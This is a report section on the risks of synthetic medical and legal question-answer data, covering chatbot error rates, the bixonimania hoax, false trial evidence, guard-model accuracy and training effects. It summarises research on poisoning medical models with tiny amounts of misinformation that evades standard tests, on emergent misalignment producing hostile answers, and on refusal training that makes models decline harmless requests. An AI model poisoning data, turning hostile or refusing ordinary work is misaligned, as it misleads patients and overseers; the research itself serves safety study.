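*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared eight physicians with recent models in 150 simulated consultations in Polish. Physician reviewers rated the initial treatment plan poor or very poor in 26.3% of cases for the physicians, 20.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.7% for GPT-5.6-sol, 6.0% for Kimi K3 and 5.3% for Claude Opus 5. Staff of the company behind Doctorina, a commercial system in the same test, wrote the study. The reviewers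 graded the physicians and these four models in separate rounds, and the physicians had to work by text and could not examine the patients.

Other comparisons had mixed results. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, 17% of experts' answers about weight-loss surgery were incorrect, compared with 5% of chatbots' answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave no incorrect answers. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, models taking an examination in prenatal diagnosis matched or beat physicians at recalling facts, but even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below a chief physician on case descriptions.

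The best current models therefore probably make no more errors than a generalist given the same written description. A patient's own doctor usually has more information, including the medical record and a physical examination, and can correct the plan at the next visit.

### Legal answers

Researchers have studied legal advice less often, and have mostly measured its quality rather than its harm. For *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 25 legal experts turned 461 Chinese and US court cases into simulated clients. Each client gives the losing or winning party's account of the case, which is often incomplete or legally mistaken. A model plays the lawyer, questions the client for up to ten turns and writes a memo. A panel of other models grades the interview and the memo against criteria the experts wrote.

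GPT-5.5 came first among 26 models with a score of 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning. It scored 0.576 for asking the follow-up questions that the experts considered necessary and 0.541 for addressing the legal issues that decided the case. It scored much higher, 0.934, for making claims that the consultation supported. As in the medical studies, its main weakness was leaving things out more than making things up. LegalOne-8B, a small model specialised for law, came last with 0.076 for reasoning and 0.268 for supported claims.

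Models also tended to accept the client's own legal theory and build a favourable analysis on it. They did worse with clients who deferred to the lawyer or volunteered little, and these clients may be the least able to spot a mistake. The benchmark does not measure losses, and human lawyers did not take the same test, so a score of 0.562 doesn't mean that 44% of clients would lose out.

The support score covers only claims about the client's case, so it does not count invented statutes or judgments. The closest figure among these studies comes from the medical audit in *BMJ Open*, where none of the five chatbots produced a fully accurate reference list and the references were on average 40% complete. A legal citation can also fail when its source is real. Pang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legal-R1* that a legal source must be in force, apply in the right jurisdiction, carry enough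 authority and fit the client's facts. A case on a similar subject can fail any of these tests, and the law a model learned in training may be out of date.

### Errors that a lay reader could notice

Some of the errors in these studies are easier to notice than others. The researchers didn't ask lay readers to find them, so the last column of this table is a judgement based on what a reader would need to know to spot each error.

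| Kind of error | Example | Could a lay reader notice it? |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | Milk from a breast affected by herpes is safe for a baby | Rarely, unless they check a reliable source |
| Missed urgency | See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours about a severe asthma attack | Rarely, and the reassurance discourages checking |
| Missing follow-up question | Advice on bleeding in pregnancy without asking how many weeks pregnant the patient is | Sometimes, if they know that the detail matters |
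| Wrong jurisdiction | The US rule on police stops, given to someone stopped in London | Often, if the answer names the country or the law |
| Out-of-date rule | A filing deadline that has since changed | Only if the answer has a date and they look for a newer rule |
| Invented reference | A journal article or court case that doesn't exist | Yes, by searching for it |

An invented reference is the easiest of these errors to expose, because a reader needs only a search engine. A reader can also spot the wrong jurisdiction fairly easily when an answer based on German law cites the German statute, but not when it says only "the law requires". Omissions are the hardest to see. Wu and colleagues note that an incomplete answer looks the same as a complete one to somebody who already trusts the source. Since omissions made up most of the severe medical errors, the most harmful errors are probably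 also among the hardest to notice.

Models can also have trouble noticing that a question is missing something. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) removed either the correct option or necessary context from 100 medical exam questions. It added an option for this situation and told the models about it. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash still chose a wrong answer in 6 to 20 of the 100 cases, depending on the model and what was missing. People seeking advice seldom offer such an option, so the models may do worse in ordinary use.

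### Why a dataset differs from a live model

GPT-3.5 wrote the replies in *ChatMed-Dataset*, and they don't improve when OpenAI releases better models. In 2026, someone who downloads a dataset from that period still gets the errors made in 2023, unless a filter or a reviewer has removed them. PsyPost lists the ChatGPT version in the *BMJ Open* audit as 3.5, first available in November 2022, so the audit is a poor guide to today's ChatGPT but a more useful one to datasets from the same period.

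Newer models generally make fewer errors on fixed tests. Rao and colleagues found that later releases in the GPT, Gemini and Grok families mostly outscored earlier ones on the same 29 cases. In real use, however, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of high-risk conversations rose steadily from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. Their comparison does not hold the questions constant, and people may have brought harder problems to the later models. Each conversation was also scored by its worst reply, so longer conversations had more chances to be rated high-risk. Even so, the finding makes it unsafe to assume that a dataset from a newer model has fewer dangerous answers.

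Synthetic answers can also go out of date. A pair generated from a 2022 guideline still gives the 2022 recommendation after the guideline is revised. The guideline-based pairs by Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues do not mention the guideline, so a reader can't check for a newer edition. A live system can search current sources. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the systems with the fewest severe errors were clinical tools that retrieve medical literature before answering. But retrieval doesn't prevent outdated answers when the system searches only old question-answer pairs.

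Even an up-to-date question-answer pair cannot respond to its reader. Of the free-text triage answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected on the emergency cases, 60% included both advice to seek more urgent care if some further sign was present and a request to check for or report that sign. A chatbot user can reply with the result and get a new recommendation, but someone reading a stored pair has to apply the advice alone, if the pair includes it at all.

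Stored pairs also fit their readers poorly, because the model wrote each one for a different person, often an invented one. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had the judge rate the same replies again with a summary of what each user had disclosed in earlier conversations. The judge rated about a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe as unsafe for that user. Fitness advice, for example, looked low-risk until the user's medical conditions were taken into account. The answers in a dataset likewise take no account of the reader's history.

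Finally, a dataset preserves only one of the many answers a model could have given. Nkansah and colleagues ran Doctorina twice on the same 150 cases. In 22 of them, the main diagnosis was right in one run and wrong in the other, or one run failed. Everyone who finds a bad question-answer pair in a dataset gets the same bad answer, even though a chatbot might have given some of them a good one.

These differences don't all make datasets worse. Developers can discard weak answers before release, and many pairs are exam-style questions that few patients would ask. A particular dataset's rate could therefore be well above or below the 5% to 13.5% that Draelos and colleagues found for three of their four chatbots. The only way to find out is to grade a sample of that dataset.

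### From errors to injuries

Error rates count answers that could cause harm. An injury follows only if someone finds the answer, believes it, acts on it and is a patient for whom it is dangerous, and if nobody intervenes first. Draelos and colleagues calculate that if 5% of answers were unsafe, the roughly 43 million Americans who ask chatbots medical questions at least monthly would receive more than two million unsafe answers a month. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. These figures show how many people are exposed, but not how many were hurt.

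Some people act on what they read. Cha describes a survey of about 5,600 American adults in which 14% of those who used AI for health information said it had led them to skip seeing a provider they would otherwise have seen. Some of the skipped visits will have been unnecessary, but others may have been needed, and the survey data don't distinguish between them.

Few injuries have been documented. Draelos and colleagues mention a published case in which ChatGPT falsely reassured an elderly man who was having a transient ischaemic attack, a brief blockage of blood to the brain, which delayed his care. They also list reported successes, including one in which ChatGPT sent a man with a dangerous breakdown of muscle tissue to hospital. Most of these accounts come from news outlets or social media, where unusual stories spread best, so counting them doesn't show how harm compares with benefit.

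More systematic evidence is limited to triage tools. The review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found under-triage rates of 2% to 17%, but no study that reported a serious adverse event attributable to the tool. This is mildly reassuring, but the studies that measured under-triage covered only 126 to 877 assessments each, too few to rule out rare but serious harm. Harm can also go unrecorded because, as Draelos and colleagues point out, nobody is likely to search a patient's chatbot history after a catastrophe.

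Almost nothing is known about injuries that resulted from synthetic data. None of these studies tried to trace one. An investigator would have to recover the exact answer the patient saw, then establish where it came from. This is feasible if the answer was copied from the dataset onto a website, since its wording can be matched, or if it came from a retrieval system whose operator logs the passages it uses. A fine-tuned model keeps no record of which training pairs shaped a reply, so an injury might never be traced to the data, even if the model's advice clearly caused it.

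## What happens when another AI system treats the data as authoritative?

Generated text can seem more authoritative once a second AI system repeats it. When a model draws on a retrieved question-answer pair, its reply may leave out the original's caveats, such as a dataset card limiting the pair to research or a note that the patient is invented. If someone then publishes the reply, the next system to search the web finds what looks like a second source. Fine-tuning a model on the pair separates the claim from its origin even more completely. The best-documented example of a claim spreading this way is about an eye condition that doesn't exist.

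### An invented eye condition

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show how information gets from the web into a chatbot's answers. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted without peer review) about a condition they called bixonimania. It supposedly turned the eyelids pink after too much exposure to blue light from screens.

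The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), went online on 26 April. It put the frequency of the condition at about 1 in 90,000 people and described a program that detected it with 92% accuracy. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May. It described a trial in which four weeks of daily blue light increased pigmentation around the eyes by 15%, compared with less than 2% in a control group.

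The team filled both papers with signs that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser". His university doesn't exist, and the listed funder is a "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation". The first paper thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory on the USS Enterprise. Its results section includes the words "this entire paper is made up", and the second paper describes its participants as "made-up individuals".

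Anyone who read either paper in full would see these signs, but neither abstract contains an admission that the work is invented. The closest thing to a warning is the second abstract's reference to "Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z", which a dermatologist would recognise as nonsense because the real scale runs from I to VI. A search system that stores only abstracts, or splits papers into short passages, could therefore return the symptoms and the cause without the admission.

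The first preprint also contains something close to medical advice. It claims that doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis, and that most patients recover after wearing blue-light glasses for two weeks. Someone with conjunctivitis could read this and buy glasses instead of getting treatment.

Chatbots soon presented bixonimania as a real condition. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* gives examples from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some questions named the condition, while others only described discoloured eyelids.

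In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls that the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other explanations for pink eyelids. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

Osmanovic Thunström mainly attributes the result to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The dates suggest that live web search also played a part. Developers usually need months to train and release a model, and the first preprint had been online for less than a week by the end of April. The blog posts, which began in March, may have been enough to produce the earliest answers.

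The condition then appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. In November 2024, *Cureus* published a study of 250 patients in India with periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark circles around the eyes. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) stated that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made chatbots more likely to treat the condition as real, though she gives no measurements.

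*Cureus* retracted the study on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), gives the reason as three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and records that the authors disagree. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI in science, attributes part of the condition's spread to human researchers who relied on AI-generated text. That may be how the reference got into this study, but the notice does not establish it.

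*Nature* reported the experiment in early April 2026. On 10 April the preprint server withdrew the second paper for "fabricated and non-authentic content", according to its notice, *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024). The notice still carries the invented authors' names.

Smithsonian magazine reports that as late as 2025, ChatGPT might have suggested bixonimania to someone with sore eyes and pink eyelids. After *Nature*'s report, several chatbots began to give corrected answers. It is unclear whether this was because newer models are better at recognising hoaxes or because they could find news articles that exposed this one.

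### From fake papers to question-answer pairs

The bixonimania texts were fake research papers and blog posts, so they are only partly comparable to question-answer pairs. A preprint with a university address and a list of references looks more authoritative than a row in a dataset. The word "bixonimania" was also new, so a search for it returned no accurate text to contradict the hoax. Most synthetic pairs concern real conditions, for which a search would find guidelines and textbooks as well. One bad pair about asthma would probably affect answers about asthma much less than the preprints affected answers about bixonimania.

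Question-answer pairs can lose their warnings too, and the problem may be worse for them. Chatbots left out the preprints' warnings even though these were in the text itself. A pair's warning is usually on the dataset card, which a retrieval system may never load. Licence terms can disappear in the same way when someone reuses the data.

Developers sometimes deliberately remove signs of a claim's origin. For *MIRIAD*, Zheng, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write question-answer pairs from passages of medical papers, then deleted any pairs containing phrases such as "according to the passage". The remaining pairs can be understood without their sources, but a finding from a single paper can also read like established fact. MIRIAD keeps a link from each pair to its paper, which helps if the system using the pair passes the link on.

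A similar program could turn the sentence in *Cureus* into a question about the causes of dark eyelids, with a peer-reviewed study as the source of the answer. MIRIAD itself is unlikely to include bixonimania, because 98.4% of its source text dates from 1970 to 2021. Newer collections are at greater risk of this kind of error. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit that flagged thousands of references in open-access biomedical papers as probable fabrications. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. A claim with a fake reference may still be true, but a developer who generates question-answer pairs from the paper can't assume that anyone has verified it.

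### False evidence in the prompt

Bixonimania shows that chatbots can repeat false sources, but not how often. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026). They began with 203 questions from Cochrane reviews, which are expert summaries of medical research. Each question asks whether a treatment leads to a higher, lower or similar outcome compared with an alternative, and comes with reports of the relevant clinical trials, about two on average.

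The team had GPT-5-mini replace the treatment's name throughout the question and the trial reports, leaving everything else unchanged. There were four kinds of replacement:

- an invented word, such as "blirbex"
- a different real treatment, such as penicillin
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball or a SIM card
- a toxic or illicit substance, such as mustard gas or heroin, with "toxic dose" added where an overdose can kill

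This produced 809 altered questions. Nine models answered them with and without the trial reports, and could always choose "uncertain". In other runs, the team prompted the models to be sceptical or to act as an experienced clinician. The team also repeated the test with free-form answers, since people seldom ask chatbots to choose from four labels.

Without the trial reports, the models chose "uncertain" more often, which suggests they could sometimes recognise an absurd treatment. With the reports, they answered much as they did for the real treatment, whether the replacement was an invented word or a poison. In one model's answer, 80% of people in the "ladder" group had started HIV treatment within a year, compared with 72% of those given standard care.

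The instruction to be sceptical helped only a little. With it, each model's average rate of "uncertain" answers was less than 13 percentage points higher for the altered questions than for the originals. Giving the models a clinician role made no difference. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and neither did a model specially trained on medical text.

Mo and colleagues also looked for refusals, by hand and with an automated check, and found none prompted by safety. Every model answered every version of the questions. The only safety refusals came earlier, when GPT-5-mini declined to write three of the altered trial reports about toxic substances. A model's safety training may therefore stop it from writing false evidence but not from summarising false evidence that someone else supplies.

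The models' written reasoning rarely identified a problem. When the trial reports were present, up to 80% of outputs about toxic substances contained no sign of doubt. Another model classified the outputs, and its labels matched those of human graders on 90% of a sample of 70. Some other outputs mentioned that something was odd but explained it away, for instance by supposing that "SIM card" meant a flat material that the body could perhaps absorb.

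The team trained a simple classifier to distinguish objects from treatments using the internal representations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. After "toaster" had appeared about six times in the altered trial reports, the classifier consistently labelled the model's representation of the word as a treatment. Random medical text containing the word did not have this effect, so the change came from how the reports used it.

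These results don't all show that the models failed, because the questions asked what the studies found, and a faithful summary of a trial of "blirbex" should match the trial. Mo and colleagues accept that following the evidence is usually desirable, and they don't prescribe how a model should answer in every case. They are concerned that the models were nearly as willing to follow evidence for poisons, without adding a warning. The evidence was also unusually persuasive, because it consisted of real trial reports with only the treatment's name changed. A short question-answer pair might influence a model's answer less.

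The altered questions are synthetic question-answer data with dangerous content. The team warns against using them to train models or support clinical decisions, but this warning appears in the paper, not in each question. A developer who collected the questions automatically could miss it.

### What retrieval gains from question-answer pairs

Developers have had a practical reason to let models search question-answer pairs, because some earlier models did better with them than with ordinary text. Zheng and colleagues tested this with MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. They gave each model up to 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of retrieved text, either as MIRIAD pairs or as raw passages from the same literature, and also tested the models with no retrieved text. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

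| Search program | Answering model | MIRIAD pairs | Raw passages | No retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Large | Mixtral 8x7B | 59.7 | 55.9 | 53.5 |
| BGE-Large | Llama 3.1 8B | 59.4 | 55.9 | 56.1 |
| BGE-Large | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.2 | 74.6 | 76.8 |
| MiniLM | Mixtral 8x7B | 56.4 | 54.9 | 53.5 |
| MiniLM | Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1 | 53.1 | 56.1 |
| MiniLM | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.4 | 75.5 | 76.8 |

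The pairs beat the raw passages in every comparison. Zheng and colleagues put the average relative gain at 5.13%, although the six published comparisons average about 4.3%. A likely reason is that pairs are short, typically under 100 words, so several fit in the space that a single passage can take up. But a short answer has little room for who took part in a study or how certain its result was.

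Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model in the test, gained almost nothing from the pairs. Compared with no retrieval, its score rose by 0.4 percentage points with one search program and fell by 0.4 with the other. Today's leading models are much stronger, so they would probably gain even less from pairs that GPT-3.5 wrote, at least on exam questions. Retrieval can still help them with unusual facts or, if the collection is up to date, with recent guidelines.

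The test measured only the benefit of pairs that were mostly sound. It didn't measure what happens when the search returns a wrong pair, and the results from Mo and colleagues are relevant there. With a current model, an operator who adds a large synthetic collection may be accepting the risk of wrong pairs for very little extra accuracy.

### False and harmful advice in training

False content in training data can be hard to notice and hard to remove. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-poisoning Attacks*, replaced a small part of a large training collection with medical misinformation. The smallest amount with a measurable effect was 0.001% of the tokens, or one in 100,000. In one experiment, this amount of vaccine misinformation increased the model's harmful output by 4.8%.

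That increase is modest, but the altered models scored as well as unaltered ones on standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed it. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, found the same weakness in testing using a different method. They inserted false medical facts by directly editing about 1% of a model's internal numbers, and its performance on other medical tasks stayed about the same.

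Both teams deliberately introduced false claims about chosen subjects. Errors in an ordinary synthetic dataset are more likely to be scattered over many topics, where correct text elsewhere in the training data can outweigh them. The exception is an error that the generating model makes repeatedly. If GPT-3.5 gave the same outdated recommendation each time a topic came up, a dataset it wrote could contain that recommendation thousands of times, and the effect would be closer to that of deliberate misinformation.

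Fine-tuning on bad advice can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned open models on one of three sets of harmful answers: bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. They then asked the models open-ended questions on other subjects, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Up to 40% of the answers were coherent but harmful or hostile to people.

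Wrong legal answers can have a similar effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports this in models fine-tuned on incorrect answers in several subjects, including health and law. One explanation is that a model can fit such data either by learning many separate false facts or by learning to write like someone who gives bad advice, a habit that applies to any subject. The OpenAI researchers found internal features that supported this explanation.

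The training sets in these experiments consisted largely or entirely of bad answers, so the results don't show that a few mistakes in a medical dataset will make a model hostile. When the OpenAI team mixed correct and incorrect answers, the broader effect appeared only once the incorrect share reached somewhere between about a quarter and three quarters, depending on the subject. A few hundred good examples were enough to reverse most of the effect. The larger danger is that someone will mistakenly train a model on a dataset that contains bad advice on purpose, such as one that researchers built to test safety.

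### Can current models discount weak sources?

One partly convincing reply is that the best current models know more medicine and law than the models in these experiments, and can compare a doubtful source with better ones. *Quo Vadis?* concludes that recent generations of models have fewer problems of this kind, though the problems have "by no means disappeared". A model that already knows the right answer also needs a retrieved pair less, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results suggest. A model that can search the web may find a correction published after it was trained.

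However, a model that knows something is false may not act on that knowledge. *When Helpfulness Backfires* tested this with drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. A model that knows the two names refer to the same drug has enough information to object to a request that treats them as different drugs. The models did not reliably object, and some wrote the misinformation they were asked for. These were direct requests, not retrieved texts, but they show the same gap between what a model knows and what it writes.

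Mo and colleagues tried two ways of making models less likely to accept false evidence. In one, a second model flagged implausible or dangerous evidence before the first model answered. In the other, the model first answered from its own knowledge and was then given that answer alongside the evidence. With both methods, the models identified implausible treatments more often in their reasoning and gave slightly more "uncertain" answers. But they still tended to accept the evidence, even after the prompt had pointed out its flaws.

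The team tried these remedies on only two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The nine models in the main test included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, lighter versions of 2025 models, but none as capable as the leading models of late 2026. These newer models may well reject a trial of mustard gas. Their developers have also had time to respond to the publicity about bixonimania, so asking about that condition is no longer a good test.

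Most errors in synthetic question-answer data are plausible, which makes them harder to reject than an absurd treatment. An answer might suit most patients but not the one asking, or give a legal deadline that has since changed. A model can discount such an answer only if it has some sign that the source is weak, but retrieved question-answer pairs often come without their dataset card, author or date. Favouring reputable publications would not always help either. Between November 2024 and March 2026, a chatbot that gave peer-reviewed journals more weight than blogs would have been more likely to present bixonimania as real, because one such journal had described it as an emerging condition.

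## What do refusals and safety filters catch, and what do they miss?

A model often can't recognise a bad question-answer pair once it has retrieved one, so developers would do better to stop the pair earlier. Refusals and safety filters are easy ways to try, because both run automatically on any number of answers. They are useful against instructions for building weapons or encouragement of self-harm, where the subject or the user's purpose reveals the danger, but they do little to catch a wrong dose or filing deadline, because the answer looks like any other helpful one.

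### How a model learns to refuse

Developers teach refusal mainly through fine-tuning. They collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and mix these pairs with ordinary instructions and answers. Training on this mixture makes the model more likely to decline requests that resemble the harmful ones. Many developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the model's replies guide the training.

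The resemblance can be superficial. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) divided typical refusals into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned four small open models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying which parts of the refusal the safety examples contained. They tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless requests with alarming wording.

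When the safety examples contained both a stock refusal and an explanation, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 39% of the harmless requests in one test set and 41% in another. For instance, it declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. When the examples contained only the explanation, it answered 71% and 60%. Both versions complied with at most 6% of the harmful requests. Kim and Kim conclude that training on the stock refusal makes a model react to surface wording instead of meaning. Words such as "overdose" and "opioid" occur in both harmful requests and routine medical ones, so the same effect could plausibly make a model refuse a nurse's question. But commercial models go through much more elaborate training, so these percentages don't apply to them.

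Refusal is a weak safeguard when a developer is generating a dataset, because little in the prompts would trigger it. Developers typically request an exam question, a teaching case or a lawyer's reply to an invented client. Any danger comes from a mistake in the answer, which doesn't exist yet at the point when the model could refuse. Even false trial reports about poisons drew no safety refusals from the models that Mo and colleagues tested.

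### How a safety filter sorts text

A safety filter is often another language model, called a guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which classifies text instead of replying to it. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Llama Guard's prompt contains a conversation and a list of harm categories, each with a code. The first line of its output must be "safe" or "unsafe". If the text is unsafe, a second line lists the codes of the violated categories. Operators can also use the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" as a score and choose their own threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but flags more harmless text.

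*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) puts current open guard models at between 1 and 9 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Many of the models that generate medical datasets are far larger. A guard model will therefore often have less medical or legal knowledge than the model whose answers it screens, so it would be poorly suited to spotting mistakes even if it were used for that.

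### What counts as "specialised advice"

Several filters take their categories from MLCommons, an industry association that develops AI benchmarks. One of the 12 hazards in its safety benchmark, AILuminate, is specialised advice, meaning advice on medical, legal, financial or electoral matters. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) allows an answer to give such advice if it includes a disclaimer anywhere in the text, and a suggestion to consult a professional counts as one. An answer is unacceptable if it gives the advice without a disclaimer, or if it presents a dangerous activity or object as categorically safe.

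The guidance for human raters on this category includes the instruction "do not evaluate for accuracy". Raters check only whether an answer contains advice and whether it contains a disclaimer. Ghosh and colleagues also list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards that the benchmark does not cover. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* similarly describes the test as a check for advice given without at least a recommendation to consult someone.

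The model card for Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* sets a stricter rule, with no exception for disclaimers. Its wording is nearly the same as an earlier definition in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which covers responses that contain specialised financial, medical or legal advice, or that indicate that dangerous activities or objects are safe. That version of the benchmark had no tests for this category. NVIDIA also lists specialised advice among the categories of the newer Llama Guard 4.

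The table applies both definitions literally to an answer that tells a patient how much of a drug to take. A real filter might not follow its definition exactly.

| Answer | Under AILuminate | Under Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right dose, no disclaimer | Unacceptable | Unsafe |
| Right dose, with a disclaimer | Acceptable | Unsafe |
| Wrong dose, no disclaimer | Unacceptable | Unsafe |
| Wrong dose, with a disclaimer | Acceptable | Unsafe |

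Under both definitions, the verdict is the same whether the dose is right or wrong, and the same would be true of a deadline for filing an appeal. Llama Guard 3's elections category, by contrast, covers only factually incorrect information about voting. Meta warns that the elections, defamation and intellectual property categories may need up-to-date factual knowledge. It doesn't include specialised advice in that warning, presumably because a filter can apply the definition without knowing whether the advice is correct.

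There is a reasonable case for rules of this kind, because a rater with no medical training can tell whether an answer includes a disclaimer, and different raters will mostly agree. Few general-purpose filters could reliably judge a dose. But the rules leave the developer of a medical or legal dataset with two poor options. Under Meta's definition, the filter should flag nearly every answer that recommends anything, and those answers are the reason for making the dataset. If the developer switches the category off, the filter no longer checks for bad advice. AILuminate permits switching it off, because it classes specialised advice as a contextual hazard, which implementers can exclude.

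*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), a paper on training models to reason about safety rules, adopts most of the MLCommons categories but leaves out specialised advice because that category "lacks a clear definition".

### How accurate the filters are

Meta reports that Llama Guard 3 finds 93% of unsafe replies in English, with 95% precision, and wrongly flags 4% of safe ones. These figures combine all the categories, and the model card has no separate score for specialised advice. They also come from Meta's internal test set, and Meta notes that a guard model tends to do better on tests built around its own policy.

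An independent comparison was less favourable. Cruz Filho and colleagues tested several guard models on separately labelled prompts, and Llama Guard 3 did best, with a macro-F1 score of 0.517. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and macro-F1 gives every category equal weight. The score isn't directly comparable with Meta's because the filter had to identify the right category out of seven, which is a harder task. The test also used people's requests, not the answers to them. One of the seven categories, "harmful advice", combines specialised advice with other harms that take the form of advice. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless prompts, close to Meta's own false-alarm rate for replies.

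Results on legal text vary widely between filters. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tests filters against written safety policies from several fields. On one of its legal test sets, the average F1 score was 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, 0.53 for Llama Guard 4 and 0.79 for a filter called LLM Guard. Two versions of ShieldGemma, another guard model, scored zero, meaning they caught none of the violations. Readers therefore learn very little from a developer who reports only that a dataset "passed a safety filter". These scores also measure only how closely a filter's decisions match a policy, not whether it can tell correct legal information from incorrect.

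AILuminate uses a panel of models to grade answers. Its designers chose to let as few unsafe answers through as possible, which results in a high rate of false alarms. Ghosh and colleagues consider grading errors the largest source of uncertainty they have observed in the benchmark.

### A classifier for missing referrals

The most specific published accuracy figures come from *Detecting sensitive medical responses in general purpose large language models* (2024), in which Lopez-Martinez and Bafna, two researchers at Amazon, tried to detect answers that gave unvetted medical advice without telling the user to see a professional. They wrote 40 templates for questions a shopper might ask and filled them with product names from a US drug-label database and conditions from a standard disease classification. Claude 2 (2023) reworded the questions in the style of five invented personas. It then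 answered 4,500 of them, and one annotator sorted the answers into four types.

The researchers fine-tuned several small models as classifiers on 4,000 of the labelled answers and kept 500 for testing. The table shows the results for the best one, Flan-T5-XL.

| Type of answer | Share of test answers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 1.4% | 100% | 80% |
| Refuses and refers to a professional | 23.2% | 87% | 79% |
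| Answers and refers to a professional | 65.4% | 85% | 93% |
| Answers without a referral | 10.0% | 48% | 26% |

The classifier did worst on answers without a referral, the type it was meant to find. It caught only 12 of the 47 in that part of the test and wrongly flagged 13 other answers. One likely reason is that only 410 of the training examples were of this type. Another may be that refusals and referrals usually contain recognisable phrases, while answers without a referral can be identified only by the absence of such phrases.

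A current model would probably do much better, since checking whether an answer recommends seeing a doctor is a fairly simple reading task. But even a perfect classifier of this kind would not identify harmful answers. It would flag a sound explanation of how to use a plaster if the explanation lacked a referral, but not a dangerous dose followed by "ask your doctor". Lopez-Martinez and Bafna do not claim that the answers without referrals were harmful.

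### Filtering a million answers

Even an accurate filter removes many good answers when most of the answers are good. Suppose a dataset has a million answers and 2% of them are harmful. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones would remove 18,000 harmful answers and miss 2,000. It would also remove 49,000 good answers, so only about 27% of the answers it removed would be harmful.

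The outcome depends on both the dataset and the filter. In the second column below, the harmful share is 5%, the lowest rate of unsafe answers Draelos and colleagues found for a chatbot. In the third, the share is 2% again, but the filter is much weaker, with error rates close to those of Amazon's classifier. All three columns are hypothetical.

| | 2% harmful, strong filter | 5% harmful, strong filter | 2% harmful, weak filter |
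|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 25% |
| Good answers wrongly flagged | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Harmful answers removed | 18,000 | 45,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmful answers missed | 2,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Good answers removed | 49,000 | 47,500 | 29,400 |
| Precision | 27% | 49% | 15% |

The strong filter would be well worth using, because it cuts the harmful share of the remaining answers in the first column from 2% to about 0.2%. Its assumed error rates are similar to those Meta reports for Llama Guard 3, but Meta's figures measure how well Llama Guard 3 finds violations of its own categories. For harm caused by wrong doses and deadlines, the weak filter is probably the more realistic assumption, and even that may be too optimistic. Catching more of these errors requires an accuracy check.

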